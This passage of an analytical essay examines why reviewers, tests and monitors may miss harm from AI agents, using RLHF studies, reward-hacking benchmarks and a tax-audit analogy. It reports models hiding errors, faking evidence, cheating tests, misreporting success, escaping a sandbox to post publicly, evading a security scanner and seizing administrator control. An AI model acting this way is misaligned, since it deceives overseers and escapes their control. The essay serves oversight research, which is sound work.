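π_obs has a higher J_obs than π* but a lower J, so its Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be larger. Either its Ē⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its Ē⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

The theorem therefore does not guarantee missed harm. For example, an agent that fills its log with unwanted details just to convince a sceptical reviewer that it did the work wastes effort without hiding anything.

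Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs software and can suppress its error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 3, not trying is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −2 because the user discovers it late. When the log contains no message, the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried.

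An agent that shows its errors earns 1 on average, and appears to earn 1. An agent that hides them earns ½ × 3 + ½ × (−2) = 0.5. But the reviewer values each hidden failure at 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2, so this agent appears to earn ½ × 3 + ½ × (−0.2) = 1.4, and training on the reviewer's feedback favours hiding. Training would stop favouring hiding only if the reviewer put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%. When Lang and colleagues simulated this task, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

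"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the reviewer. The agent need not plan to deceive, because training may simply have reinforced whichever command came before better ratings. The problem would disappear if the reviewer knew exactly how the agent behaves and how its environment works, because the reviewer could then calculate the average value of the agent's behavior without watching it. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. They also tried giving the learning algorithm information about what the reviewer could not see and what the reviewer believed. In three of four small tests, the algorithm then found the best policy when the standard method had not.

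### An experiment with human reviewers

Training selects in many small steps, each of which makes high-reward outputs more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects the mistakes human reviewers make.

The experiment had two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program for a competition-style problem, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could run it on their own test cases. Reviewers earned more money for correct decisions. They judged 250 questions per task, with outputs from before and after training, and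 did not know which model had produced each output.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the benchmark's two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests.

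| Training reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All reviewer errors, before → after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

If a wrong output counts as the harm, the reviewers' miss rate is the share of wrong outputs they approve. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the rise in the miss rate. Training barely improved the model's correctness. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the rise either.

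The trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch than the untrained models'. Their arguments contradicted themselves less often, and they made up evidence that readers found more convincing. Their programs were harder to read, so reviewers relied on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

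In a comparison run, the researchers rewarded the models only for correct answers, or for programs that passed all the tests. Reviewers judged 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and false approval increased much less than in the main runs. On the reading task, the arguments stayed unconvincing and reviewers often chose "unsure". Errors in the reward, rather than training itself, therefore seem to have caused most of the effect.

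*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) describes serious problems in the experiment's code. On the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable for the model. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. On the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

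Chandna and colleagues then re-ran the reading task with the general reward model. In their run of the original set-up, accuracy had slipped as the reward rose. When they gave both models the full passages, used a newer base model and allowed step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, since real reviewers cannot check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or re-run the other two settings.

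The equation U = V + X helps explain both results. A model that cannot see the relevant part of a passage can do little to raise V, and a reward model without the passage could not have rewarded it for doing so. Training could therefore raise little except X. Once both models had the passage, training raised V. The original figures are thus good evidence that reviewers' miss rates can rise steeply when approval is easier to obtain than correctness, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training creates that situation. The sizes of the increases probably do not apply to ordinary training either.

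*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later study with similar findings, reports that after training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, up 48% from the baseline. On a benchmark about product recommendations, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading with selected truths) all became more common. These counts of misleading language do not show how many bad recommendations the raters approved. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues is more relevant because its participants gave good ratings before learning the facts.

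### Mistakes that survive review

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to research. Some AI developers hope that AI agents will do much of the work of making later AI systems safe, with people reviewing the results. Much of this work consists of what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. One is judging how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Training on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those they are least likely to catch, even if no agent is attempting sabotage.

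Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers optimise agents for it more strongly. They add that safety researchers cannot rely on later experience to expose a mistake, because it might come to light only when a dangerous system is deployed.

The argument is about where the mistakes are, and it doesn't imply that there will be more of them. Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. Reviewers miss 45 of the 100. Suppose training then removes 90% of the obvious mistakes and 20% of the subtle ones, the same shares that reviewers catch, which leaves 5 obvious mistakes and 40 subtle ones. Reviewers now miss 32.5 of the 45 on average, so the miss rate rises from 45% to 72% even though the number of missed mistakes falls.

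For the number to rise as well, training must either reward something that makes mistakes harder to see, as it may have done in Wen and colleagues' experiment, or lead the agent to attempt work in which subtle mistakes are more common. Bowkis and colleagues think errors could become harder to spot over time, but they argue this without measuring it. They cite evidence from 2026 that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. This shows that agents make such errors, but Bowkis and colleagues also note that many of current models' errors are fairly easy to catch.

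### Weak selection, capped scores and labels kept out of the choice

One reply is that real selection is often too weak for this to matter. Suppose the SmartVault looks at N random plans, carries out the first that looks safe, and reports failure if none does. The chance that it carries out a fake is about 9% for N = 10 and 43% for N = 100, and it approaches 50% as N grows. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves a general bound of this kind: compared with a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N times their average rate. These errors therefore have little effect on small searches, but they limit the success rate that large searches can reach.

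The reply is sound, but a small search offers protection because the vault usually does nothing. With N = 10, it finds no acceptable plan 82% of the time. When it does act, it carries out a fake plan half the time, the same rate as after a search through a million plans.

Developers who train language models limit selection in another way, by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is large if the trained model often produces what the original almost never would. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence. Suppose the original model produces an output with a mistaken score of 10,000 once in a million tries. If the trained model produces it once in a thousand tries, the average score rises by about 10, and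 the divergence is only about 0.006 nats (the unit of this measure). The real reward model they attacked did not allow such a large gain for so little divergence. Their best input, used 1% of the time, would have raised the average reward by 0.026, with a divergence of 13.35 nats.

A second remedy is to cap the score, and Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe. In the table of invented scores, a cap at 2 would make every plan above 2 tie for first place. A random choice among them has an average true value of 2.27, and further searching cannot push it down to zero. However, the cap has to apply to each score. Kwa and colleagues show that if a developer caps only the *average* reward and keeps the penalty for divergence, the near-optimal policies are about as useless as before, because rare, enormous errors can supply the whole average while adding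 little to the penalty.

Capping scores limits how much one error can add to a plan's score, but it doesn't limit how many of the top-scoring plans are errors. A cap has no effect on verdicts of "safe" or "harmful", which already have only two values. The SmartVault's labels are of this kind, and half of the chosen plans are still fakes.

The most complete way to avoid this problem is never to use the label for selection. If the vault chose its plans without regard to how they looked on camera, the miss rate among the plans it carried out would be the same 1% as among all plans. A developer can approach this by keeping some labels for monitoring only, but the signal used for selection must not share their errors. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the training reward came only from the two simplest tests, not from the reviewers' verdicts. But that reward correlated with the reviewers'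 verdicts almost as well as one reviewer's verdicts did with another's (0.59 against 0.63), and the reviewers' miss rate still rose by 18 points.

Even a developer who keeps the labels out of training can still select by them when choosing which agent to release. In the day-and-night example, the labels catch 80% of the daytime agent's harm and 50% of the night-time agent's. Suppose the daytime agent does harm in 2% of its episodes and the night-time agent in 3%. The labels then record harm in 1.6% of the daytime agent's episodes and 1.5% of the night-time agent's. A developer who releases the agent with the better record would therefore choose the night-time agent, which does harm 50% more often.

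## Whether labels fail more often on more capable agents

Selecting plans by their labels collects errors even if the agent never improves. A separate argument holds that labels miss a larger share of harm when the agent is more capable. It has three premises:

1. Producing a convincing false appearance takes skill, and a more capable agent has more of it.
2. A more capable agent's actions are harder for the labeller to follow.
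3. The labeller improves more slowly than the agent.

If the labeller never changed, a more capable agent's skill at faking and its harder-to-follow actions would be enough to raise the miss rate. But a labeller that improved as fast as the agent could cancel the rise, so the argument also needs the premise that labellers improve more slowly than agents.

A hypothetical example shows how much the share of harms missed can depend on how fast the agent improves relative to the labeller. Suppose the odds of missing a harm are proportional to the agent's skill divided by the labeller's, and the labels initially miss 10% of harms (odds of 1 to 9). If the agent's skill doubles every year and the labeller's grows by 50%, the odds grow by a third each year, and after five years the labels miss 32% of harms. If both double every year, the labels still miss 10%.

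The argument covers only harm whose visibility depends on the agent, so it does not apply to faults such as the jammed anemometer.

### Cheating, missing a cheat, and missed cheats

Most of the evidence concerns cheating, in which an agent gets a good result by a route that the developer did not intend. (Researchers also call this reward hacking or specification gaming.) Three quantities are easy to confuse here: how often the agent cheats, what share of its cheats the labels miss, and how many missed cheats result. The last is the product of the other two and the number of runs. In this invented example, each agent completes 1,000 runs:

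| | Earlier agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a cheat | 100 | 40 |
| Share of cheats that the labels miss | 10% | 50% |
| Cheats that the labels catch | 90 | 20 |
| Missed cheats | 10 | 20 |

The later agent cheats 60% less often, but the labels miss a five times larger share of its cheats, so the number of missed cheats doubles. A developer who relies on the labels sees cheating fall from 90 runs to 20 and has no sign that more cheats are being missed.

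The number of missed cheats can fall even as the miss rate rises. If the later agent cheated in only 10 runs, the labels would miss 5 cheats, half as many as before.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, partly because more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect.

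### How often newer models cheat

On some benchmarks, newer models cheat less. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less, but there was no significant trend over time across all developers.

Gabor and colleagues caution that cheating may have moved to harder tasks instead of declining. Suppose a model never cheats on problems it can solve and cheats on 10% of those it can't. If it can solve half the problems in a benchmark, it cheats on 5% of the benchmark. A successor that cheats at the same rate on problems it can't solve, but can solve 90% of the benchmark, cheats on only 1%. On a harder benchmark where the successor can solve only half the problems, its overall rate returns to 5%.

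Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a pattern of this kind. He gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs or speeding up a program, that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never took a shortcut on the standard tasks. Thaman then made the honest work harder without changing the shortcuts, so that a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models cheated more often on the harder tasks, with the rate rising to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Those two increases are too small to be statistically significant individually, but the pattern across all 13 models is significant.

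Capability alone explains little of the difference between models. In Thaman's standard tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 had almost the same success rate (88.5% and 87.9%), but o3 cheated in 11.8% of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Training seems to matter more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the model cheated more after this training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%.

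How often a model cheats also depends on the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. The second set may have been harder, and it let the model see the entire scoring function.

Other results suggest that more capable models cheat more. NIST, the US standards agency, cites a study in which researchers made benchmark tasks impossible to pass honestly, and more capable models generally cheated more. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Claude models were an exception in that study. He also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated on the same software tasks. He describes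 the evidence on how often models cheat as mixed. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, every model attempted to cheat, with no clear trend by capability.

All these studies count only the cheats that their detectors or reviewers recognise. In the invented example, such a count would fall from 9% of runs to 2%, which overstates the improvement. Thaman checked for missed exploits by reading 50 runs that his detector had not flagged, and found none. This is only weak evidence that the detector misses few exploits, because if 2% of unflagged runs contained one, a sample of 50 would still include none about 36% of the time.

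### Whether a false appearance takes skill

The cheats that developers and evaluators have discovered have become more elaborate. Rogero's review traces the change from early reinforcement learning, in which a simulated claw fooled a human observer by hovering in front of a ball it was supposed to grab. He cites these findings from 2026:

- In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then searched online for the encoded answers and decoded them.
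- In June, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.
- In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

Some of these methods depend on the agent's skill. Anthropic documented 18 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to recover answers, and 16 failed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that, in some of their more complicated settings, models without reasoning training could not get far enough to cheat.

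However, we cannot calculate a miss rate from a list of discovered cheats, because the list leaves out undiscovered ones. At most, it can show how long discovery took. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for over two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. The company learned of this only when the system crashed in early July. Any label based on what the company knew before then would have missed it.

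An agent doesn't always need skill to mislead a labeller. Early learning algorithms found tricks like the claw's more or less by accident, and training reinforced those tricks because they scored well. An agent can also mislead a labeller because it is itself mistaken. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) describes a case in which a user asked a web agent to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and a language model acting as judge accepted the claim. A more capable agent would probably have opened the right item.

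More capable agents can therefore fake records more convincingly, but they also produce fewer misleading records by mistake. The net effect depends on whether fakes or mistakes cause more of the harm.

### Whether capable agents are harder to follow

A more capable agent can take on longer tasks, which leave more for a labeller to check. *AgentRewardBench* offers some evidence on how accurately automatic judges label such work. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs of four models carrying out tasks on websites. Experts marked each run for success, unintended side effects and repetition, and the researchers compared the experts' marks with those of 12 automatic judges. For every judge, at least 30% of the runs it marked as successful were failures.

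Ameur and colleagues cite a steep drop in judges' "sensitivity" on long records, which comes from a later analysis of these data. The drop means that judges overlooked more successes in long records. It shows that error depends on the case, but not that judges miss more harm in long records. In the same analysis, correcting each agent's success rate with error rates measured on the other agents gave estimates that ranged from 9.7 percentage points too high to 18.6 points too low.

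The most capable agent in *AgentRewardBench* also did not gain the most from the judges' mistakes. On one set of website tasks, experts found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 55.1% of the time, while a judge built on GPT-4o estimated 64.1%. For the weaker Qwen2.5-VL, the experts' figure was 33.3% and the judge's was 52.6%, so the judge overrated it by about twice as many percentage points.

Side effects, such as buying products the user did not ask for, are closer to harm than task failure is. Experts identified runs in which agents took unnecessary actions that could cause side effects. A judge built on GPT-4o mini missed 24% to 68% of these runs, depending on what information about the web page it received, and about 93% of its alarms were false. Lù and colleagues did not break these figures down by agent, so it is unclear whether the judge missed such runs more often when the agent was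 better.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of capability and task length separately. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a program of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test required both in one query.

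All the models passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was smaller for stronger models. If the visible tests serve as the label, they miss almost every failure that the hidden tests expose, whether the model is weak or strong. The miss rate is already close to 100% for weak models, so it can barely rise for stronger ones, and the number of missed failures falls because stronger models fail less.

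Longer tasks, by contrast, widened the gap. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Developers who give their most capable agents the longest tasks could therefore miss more failures than before, even though each new model does better on any given task. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but it can include ordinary bugs as well as deliberate exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

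### Code that passes its tests

A study that METR published in March 2026 compares test results with the judgments of maintainers, the people who decide what code goes into an open-source project. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects without knowing whether each change came from a person or an AI. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the changes while working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with automatic tests.

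Maintainers' judgements vary, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of these, and METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Across all attempts, the test pass rate was on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate.

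The evidence that this gap grows over time is weaker. METR estimates that it widened by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when they were released, the estimate fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from no change.

The study measures code quality rather than harm. Maintainers rejected some changes because the code did not solve the problem or broke something else, and others because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise their work after a review. Some of the later progress was in code quality, particularly between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so greater capability can also make work easier to review.

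Even a confirmed increase in the gap would not show that agents had become better at hiding defects. Suppose maintainers always reject half of the changes that pass the tests and all of those that fail. An agent that passes 40% of the time produces 80 unacceptable changes in every 100, and the tests miss 20 of them, or 25%. A better agent that passes 80% of the time produces 60 unacceptable changes, and the tests miss 40 of them, or 67%. The miss rate rises because the better agent makes fewer of the mistakes that the tests catch. A change that passes the tests is no more likely to be bad than before, but someone who relies on the tests accepts twice as many bad changes.

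### Labellers that improve too

Developers increasingly use language models as labellers, and these improve along with the agents. *EvilGenie* compared several judges on 308 submissions, 12 of which contained confirmed cheats. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed six and GPT-5 missed two, both on problems with incorrect tests. GPT-4.1, though older than both agents under review, also missed only two. A labeller may therefore not need to match the agent's ability, at least when checking a short program is easier than writing it.

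The comparison overstates the judges' ability for two reasons. People mainly reviewed submissions that at least one detector had flagged, so the figures leave out cheats that every detector missed. Short contest problems are also unusually easy to check, and Gabor and colleagues cite other research in which judges did substantially worse on larger bodies of code.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), a small preliminary study, comes closest to directly testing the whole argument. In it, more capable agents were caught less often, and more capable monitors caught more.

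Some detection methods depend on what the agent reveals. In AISI's tests, models often did not mention their cheating in their written reasoning, and when asked about it, they described it as wrong less than half the time. In Thaman's benchmark, models with visible reasoning gave no explicit rationale for 28% of their exploits. A better judge cannot find evidence in reasoning that the agent never wrote down, although it may find it in the agent's actions.

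*Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines how the balance between labellers and agents might change. It concludes that existing methods largely work well on today's systems, but identifies more than twenty ways in which they could degrade. Its argument about the future draws on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis, but it does not measure how fast labellers and agents improve.

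The premise that labellers improve more slowly than agents therefore has the least direct support. Testing it would require a series of agents, the labellers that developers used with each one, a reliable way to establish which harms occurred, and a measure of capability that cheating does not distort. METR normally estimates a model's capability from how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

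Developers also have some control over whether the premise holds. A developer can replace an automatic judge whenever it releases a stronger agent, though a judge built from the same model may make the same mistakes as the agent. Human review is harder to improve. Zhao and colleagues observe that coding agents already produce more code than any developer can review, which leaves the tests as the main check. If nobody extends the tests, they will keep missing the same failures even if the automatic judges improve.

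## Whether labels fail more often on graver harms

A rising miss rate would do little damage if the labels missed mostly trivial harms. The claim that labels are least reliable on the most dangerous failures therefore needs the further premise that labels are more likely to miss graver harms. In terms of the harm-weighted miss rate, the covariance between a harm's severity h and the chance m that the labels miss it must be positive. This premise is the easiest to doubt, since people usually notice a serious harm, such as a house fire, sooner than a minor one.

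The covariance can be positive only if something that is correlated with severity also hides the harm. This could happen in at least four ways, each under different conditions.

### How severity and concealment could go together

The same ability may let an agent do great harm and hide it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only on the company's Slack. Earlier models had given up during this task, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another task, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. The model's persistence let it both do more than earlier models and get past a check.

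Agents' ability can produce a positive covariance between the severity of a harm and the chance that the labels miss it only if ability varies among the harmful cases. Suppose a weak agent does 90 harms of severity 1, of which the labels miss 10%, and a strong agent does 10 harms of severity 100, of which they miss 50%. The labels then miss 14 of the 100 cases but 509 of the 1,090 units of harm, or 47%, even though the covariance is zero for either agent alone.

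A single agent could also produce a positive covariance by hiding its worst acts more carefully than its small ones. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) models this choice for taxpayers who can pay a fixed cost to make detection less likely. In an invented example, a shell company costs $20,000 and lowers the risk of detection from 30% to 5%. It pays for itself if detection would cost the taxpayer more than $80,000, so only large evaders buy it. The argument fails if hiding costs almost nothing, because the agent would then hide its small harms too.

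A harm can also disable the sensor or the person that would have reported it. OpenAI's long-running model once found that its commands were stuck and issued one that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out and did nothing. If it had run and one of those processes had been keeping the log, the log would have ended there. This hides severe harms in particular only if smaller accidents leave the recorder running and the labeller treats missing records as a sign of safety. A developer can prevent this by treating an interrupted log as an alarm, which makes a harm that destroys the recorder one of the easiest to find.

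Some harm appears only after the labeller has judged the reply. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for a macro, a small program that automates a spreadsheet, to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained that all the data was gone. Someone who labelled the reply before then could easily have marked it safe.

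Late harm makes the covariance positive only if graver harms tend to appear later. One reason they might is that harm can keep growing while it goes unnoticed, so the delay itself makes it graver. A fault that corrupts 10 records a day has corrupted 10 if someone finds it on the first day, and 3,650 if nobody finds it for a year.

The labeller may also never have seen a harm of that kind. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research agents to make "alien mistakes", unlike human ones. In their example, an agent writes a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under test that it is being evaluated. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.

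Unfamiliarity matters here only if unfamiliar harms are graver on average than familiar ones. Many are not graver. For example, one problem found with Sheahan's method was that ChatGPT had ended eight messages in a row with the same question. But developers already guard against the grave harms they know about, so the grave harms that still occur may more often be of a kind nobody foresaw. OpenAI's tests before deployment, for instance, had not captured the behaviour that later led the company to pause access to its long-running model.

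### Large harms are conspicuous

Large harms are usually hard to overlook, which counts against all four possibilities. They affect more people and leave more traces. If each affected person independently has a 5% chance of noticing and reporting a harm, a harm to one person goes unreported 95% of the time, compared with only 0.6% for a harm to 100 people.

OpenAI's experience gives this objection some support. After pausing access, the company built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can stop the session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, as would happen if the covariance were negative.

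However, OpenAI could replay only failures it already knew about, so the test leaves out any that no one had noticed. The low-severity misses also include the command that would have stopped every process. It did no damage, but a scale based on what could have happened might have rated it more severe.

Users' reactions are another reason to expect labels to catch grave harm. Sheahan had language models search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. If graver harm upsets users more, labels based on their reactions will catch more of it.

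This works only when the labeller can see the reaction of the person harmed. In one conversation, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The potential victim was not in the conversation. Sheahan's method flagged the conversation because the user seemed distressed, which she calls "a fortunate catch". A larger loss to the victim would not have made the conversation easier to find.

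### Accidents and concealed failures together

Severe harms can be easier to detect than minor ones when nobody is hiding them, and harder when someone is. Suppose every harm has a severity of either 1 or 100. There are 1,000 accidents, which nobody tries to hide. The labels miss 20% of the 900 minor accidents and 1% of the 100 severe ones. An agent also tries to hide some failures, half of them severe. The labels miss 40% of the minor failures and 80% of the severe ones, because the agent tries harder to hide those.

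| Harmful cases | Miss rate | Share of harm missed | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents only | 18.1% | 2.6% | Negative |
| Concealed failures only | 60.0% | 79.6% | Positive |
| 1,000 accidents and 10 concealed failures | 18.5% | 6.0% | Negative |
| 1,000 accidents and 100 concealed failures | 21.9% | 27.0% | Positive |

Labels fail more often on graver harms once there are more than about 67 concealed failures, or roughly 6% of all harmful cases. Below that, the effect of concealment is outweighed because severe accidents are easier to notice.

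The covariance can be positive even if concealment works no better for grave harms than for minor ones. If the labels missed 70% of the 200 concealed failures regardless of severity, they would miss 27% of all cases but 35% of the harm. This is because concealed failures in the example are more often severe than accidents and are also missed more often.

The answer therefore depends mainly on how common concealed failures are, which is hard to estimate from the cases that labels catch. In the example with 100 concealed failures, the agent concealed 50 of the 150 severe harms, or a third. The labels catch 99 severe accidents but only 10 severe concealed failures. A developer who looked only at those 109 cases would think that concealment accounted for about 9% of severe harms, and could conclude that severe harm is easier to notice than it is.

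### Failures that take many actions or few

Labels can limit a severe harm without catching every action that contributes to it. Suppose 1,000 actions each do a thousandth of the damage, and the labels have an independent 10% chance of catching each one. On average, the first catch comes at the tenth action, when only 1% of the damage is done. The developer can then stop the agent and retrain it. If instead two actions do all the damage, the labels miss both 81% of the time, and catching only the second is too late to prevent the harm.

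AI safety researchers call a failure "high-stakes" if a small number of actions could have catastrophic consequences. An AI escaping its developer's control in a few steps would be an example. If the escape took many steps over several months, the developer would have more chance to correct the behaviour using later labels.

A quick response does not always undo the damage. In one case, where the harm was slight, OpenAI soon closed the model's public post on GitHub, but other participants in the programming contest had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

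Gradual failures can also escape if every step looks acceptable. The calculation above assumes that each action gives the labeller a separate chance to catch the failure, which is wrong if the same disguise covers every action. OpenAI monitored whole sessions for this reason. Labels are therefore likely to miss the gravest harms when an agent completes them in a few actions or spreads them over many actions with one disguise.

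### Tax audits of the richest Americans

It is rarely possible to check labels for concealed harm against the truth, but tax audits offer an unusually good opportunity. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audits a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much income people fail to report. An audit is a kind of hindsight label, given by an examiner who checks the tax return. Guyton and colleagues analysed 105,167 such audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. (They use "evasion" for honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating.)

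The auditors found that people across most of the income distribution had failed to report about 4% to 5% of their true income. The figure was only 0.6% in the top 0.01%, so at face value the richest taxpayers were the most honest.

Later evidence made this implausible. From 2008, the US government obtained records from foreign banks and offered taxpayers protection from criminal prosecution if they disclosed hidden accounts and paid penalties. Of those who came forward, 98 had earlier had a random audit that specifically covered the reporting of foreign accounts. The auditors had found a violation in fewer than five of these audits.

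This comparison exaggerates the miss rate somewhat, because people caught in an audit would have had less reason to come forward later. But Guyton and colleagues also compared the random audits with their full lists of people who had disclosed accounts. Nearly 7% of taxpayers in the top 0.01% appeared on those lists, far more than the audits suggested.

The random audits of individuals also missed unreported income in private businesses, because they rarely examined the businesses' own accounts. Many businesses in the United States pay no corporate income tax and pass their profits on to their owners' tax returns. These profits make up less than 5% of income for the bottom 90% of taxpayers, but about 45% for the highest earners. The audits of individuals found that owners had failed to report 4.6% of this income. A separate programme audited 4,515 S corporations, a common type of these businesses,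 and found that they had failed to report 19.5% of their net income.

Even those audits found less evasion at the very top. Large S corporations whose owners were in the top 0.1% appeared to hide only about 5% of their income. But high-income owners of large S corporations were unusually likely to take part in an insurance scheme that the IRS considers abusive. Guyton and colleagues conclude that the rate is low partly because the audits missed some evasion, but they cannot measure how much.

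In the random audits, the top 1% accounted for 11.4% of unreported income. Adding estimates of evasion through foreign accounts and private businesses raises this share by 9 to 33 percentage points. The wide range comes from uncertainty about how much wealth Americans held abroad, who owned it, and how much income businesses hid.

The evidence that audits missed more at the top is strong, but the size of the correction is contested and depends on assumptions about unobserved evasion. Guyton and colleagues, whose method also allows for evasion that some auditors overlook, put the top 1%'s share of unreported income at 21.9% to 39.4%. Gerald Auten and David Splinter put it at about 18%. Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on “Income Inequality in the United States”*, object that about two thirds of the estimated under-reporting does not appear in the random audits, so the lower figure depends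 on an assumption about how well auditors detect it. Reck is also one of Guyton's co-authors.

The tax audits resemble AI oversight in that a careful review of a random sample can still miss a whole class of concealed failures. But rich taxpayers can spend more money on concealment than others, whereas copies of one AI model have the same abilities. The comparison therefore better fits a mixture of weak and strong agents, or an agent that puts more effort into hiding larger harms. The auditors also missed some cases that involved little clever concealment, because they seldom opened the businesses' accounts. A developer can correct that kind of omission by extending the checks.

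### Volkswagen's emissions software

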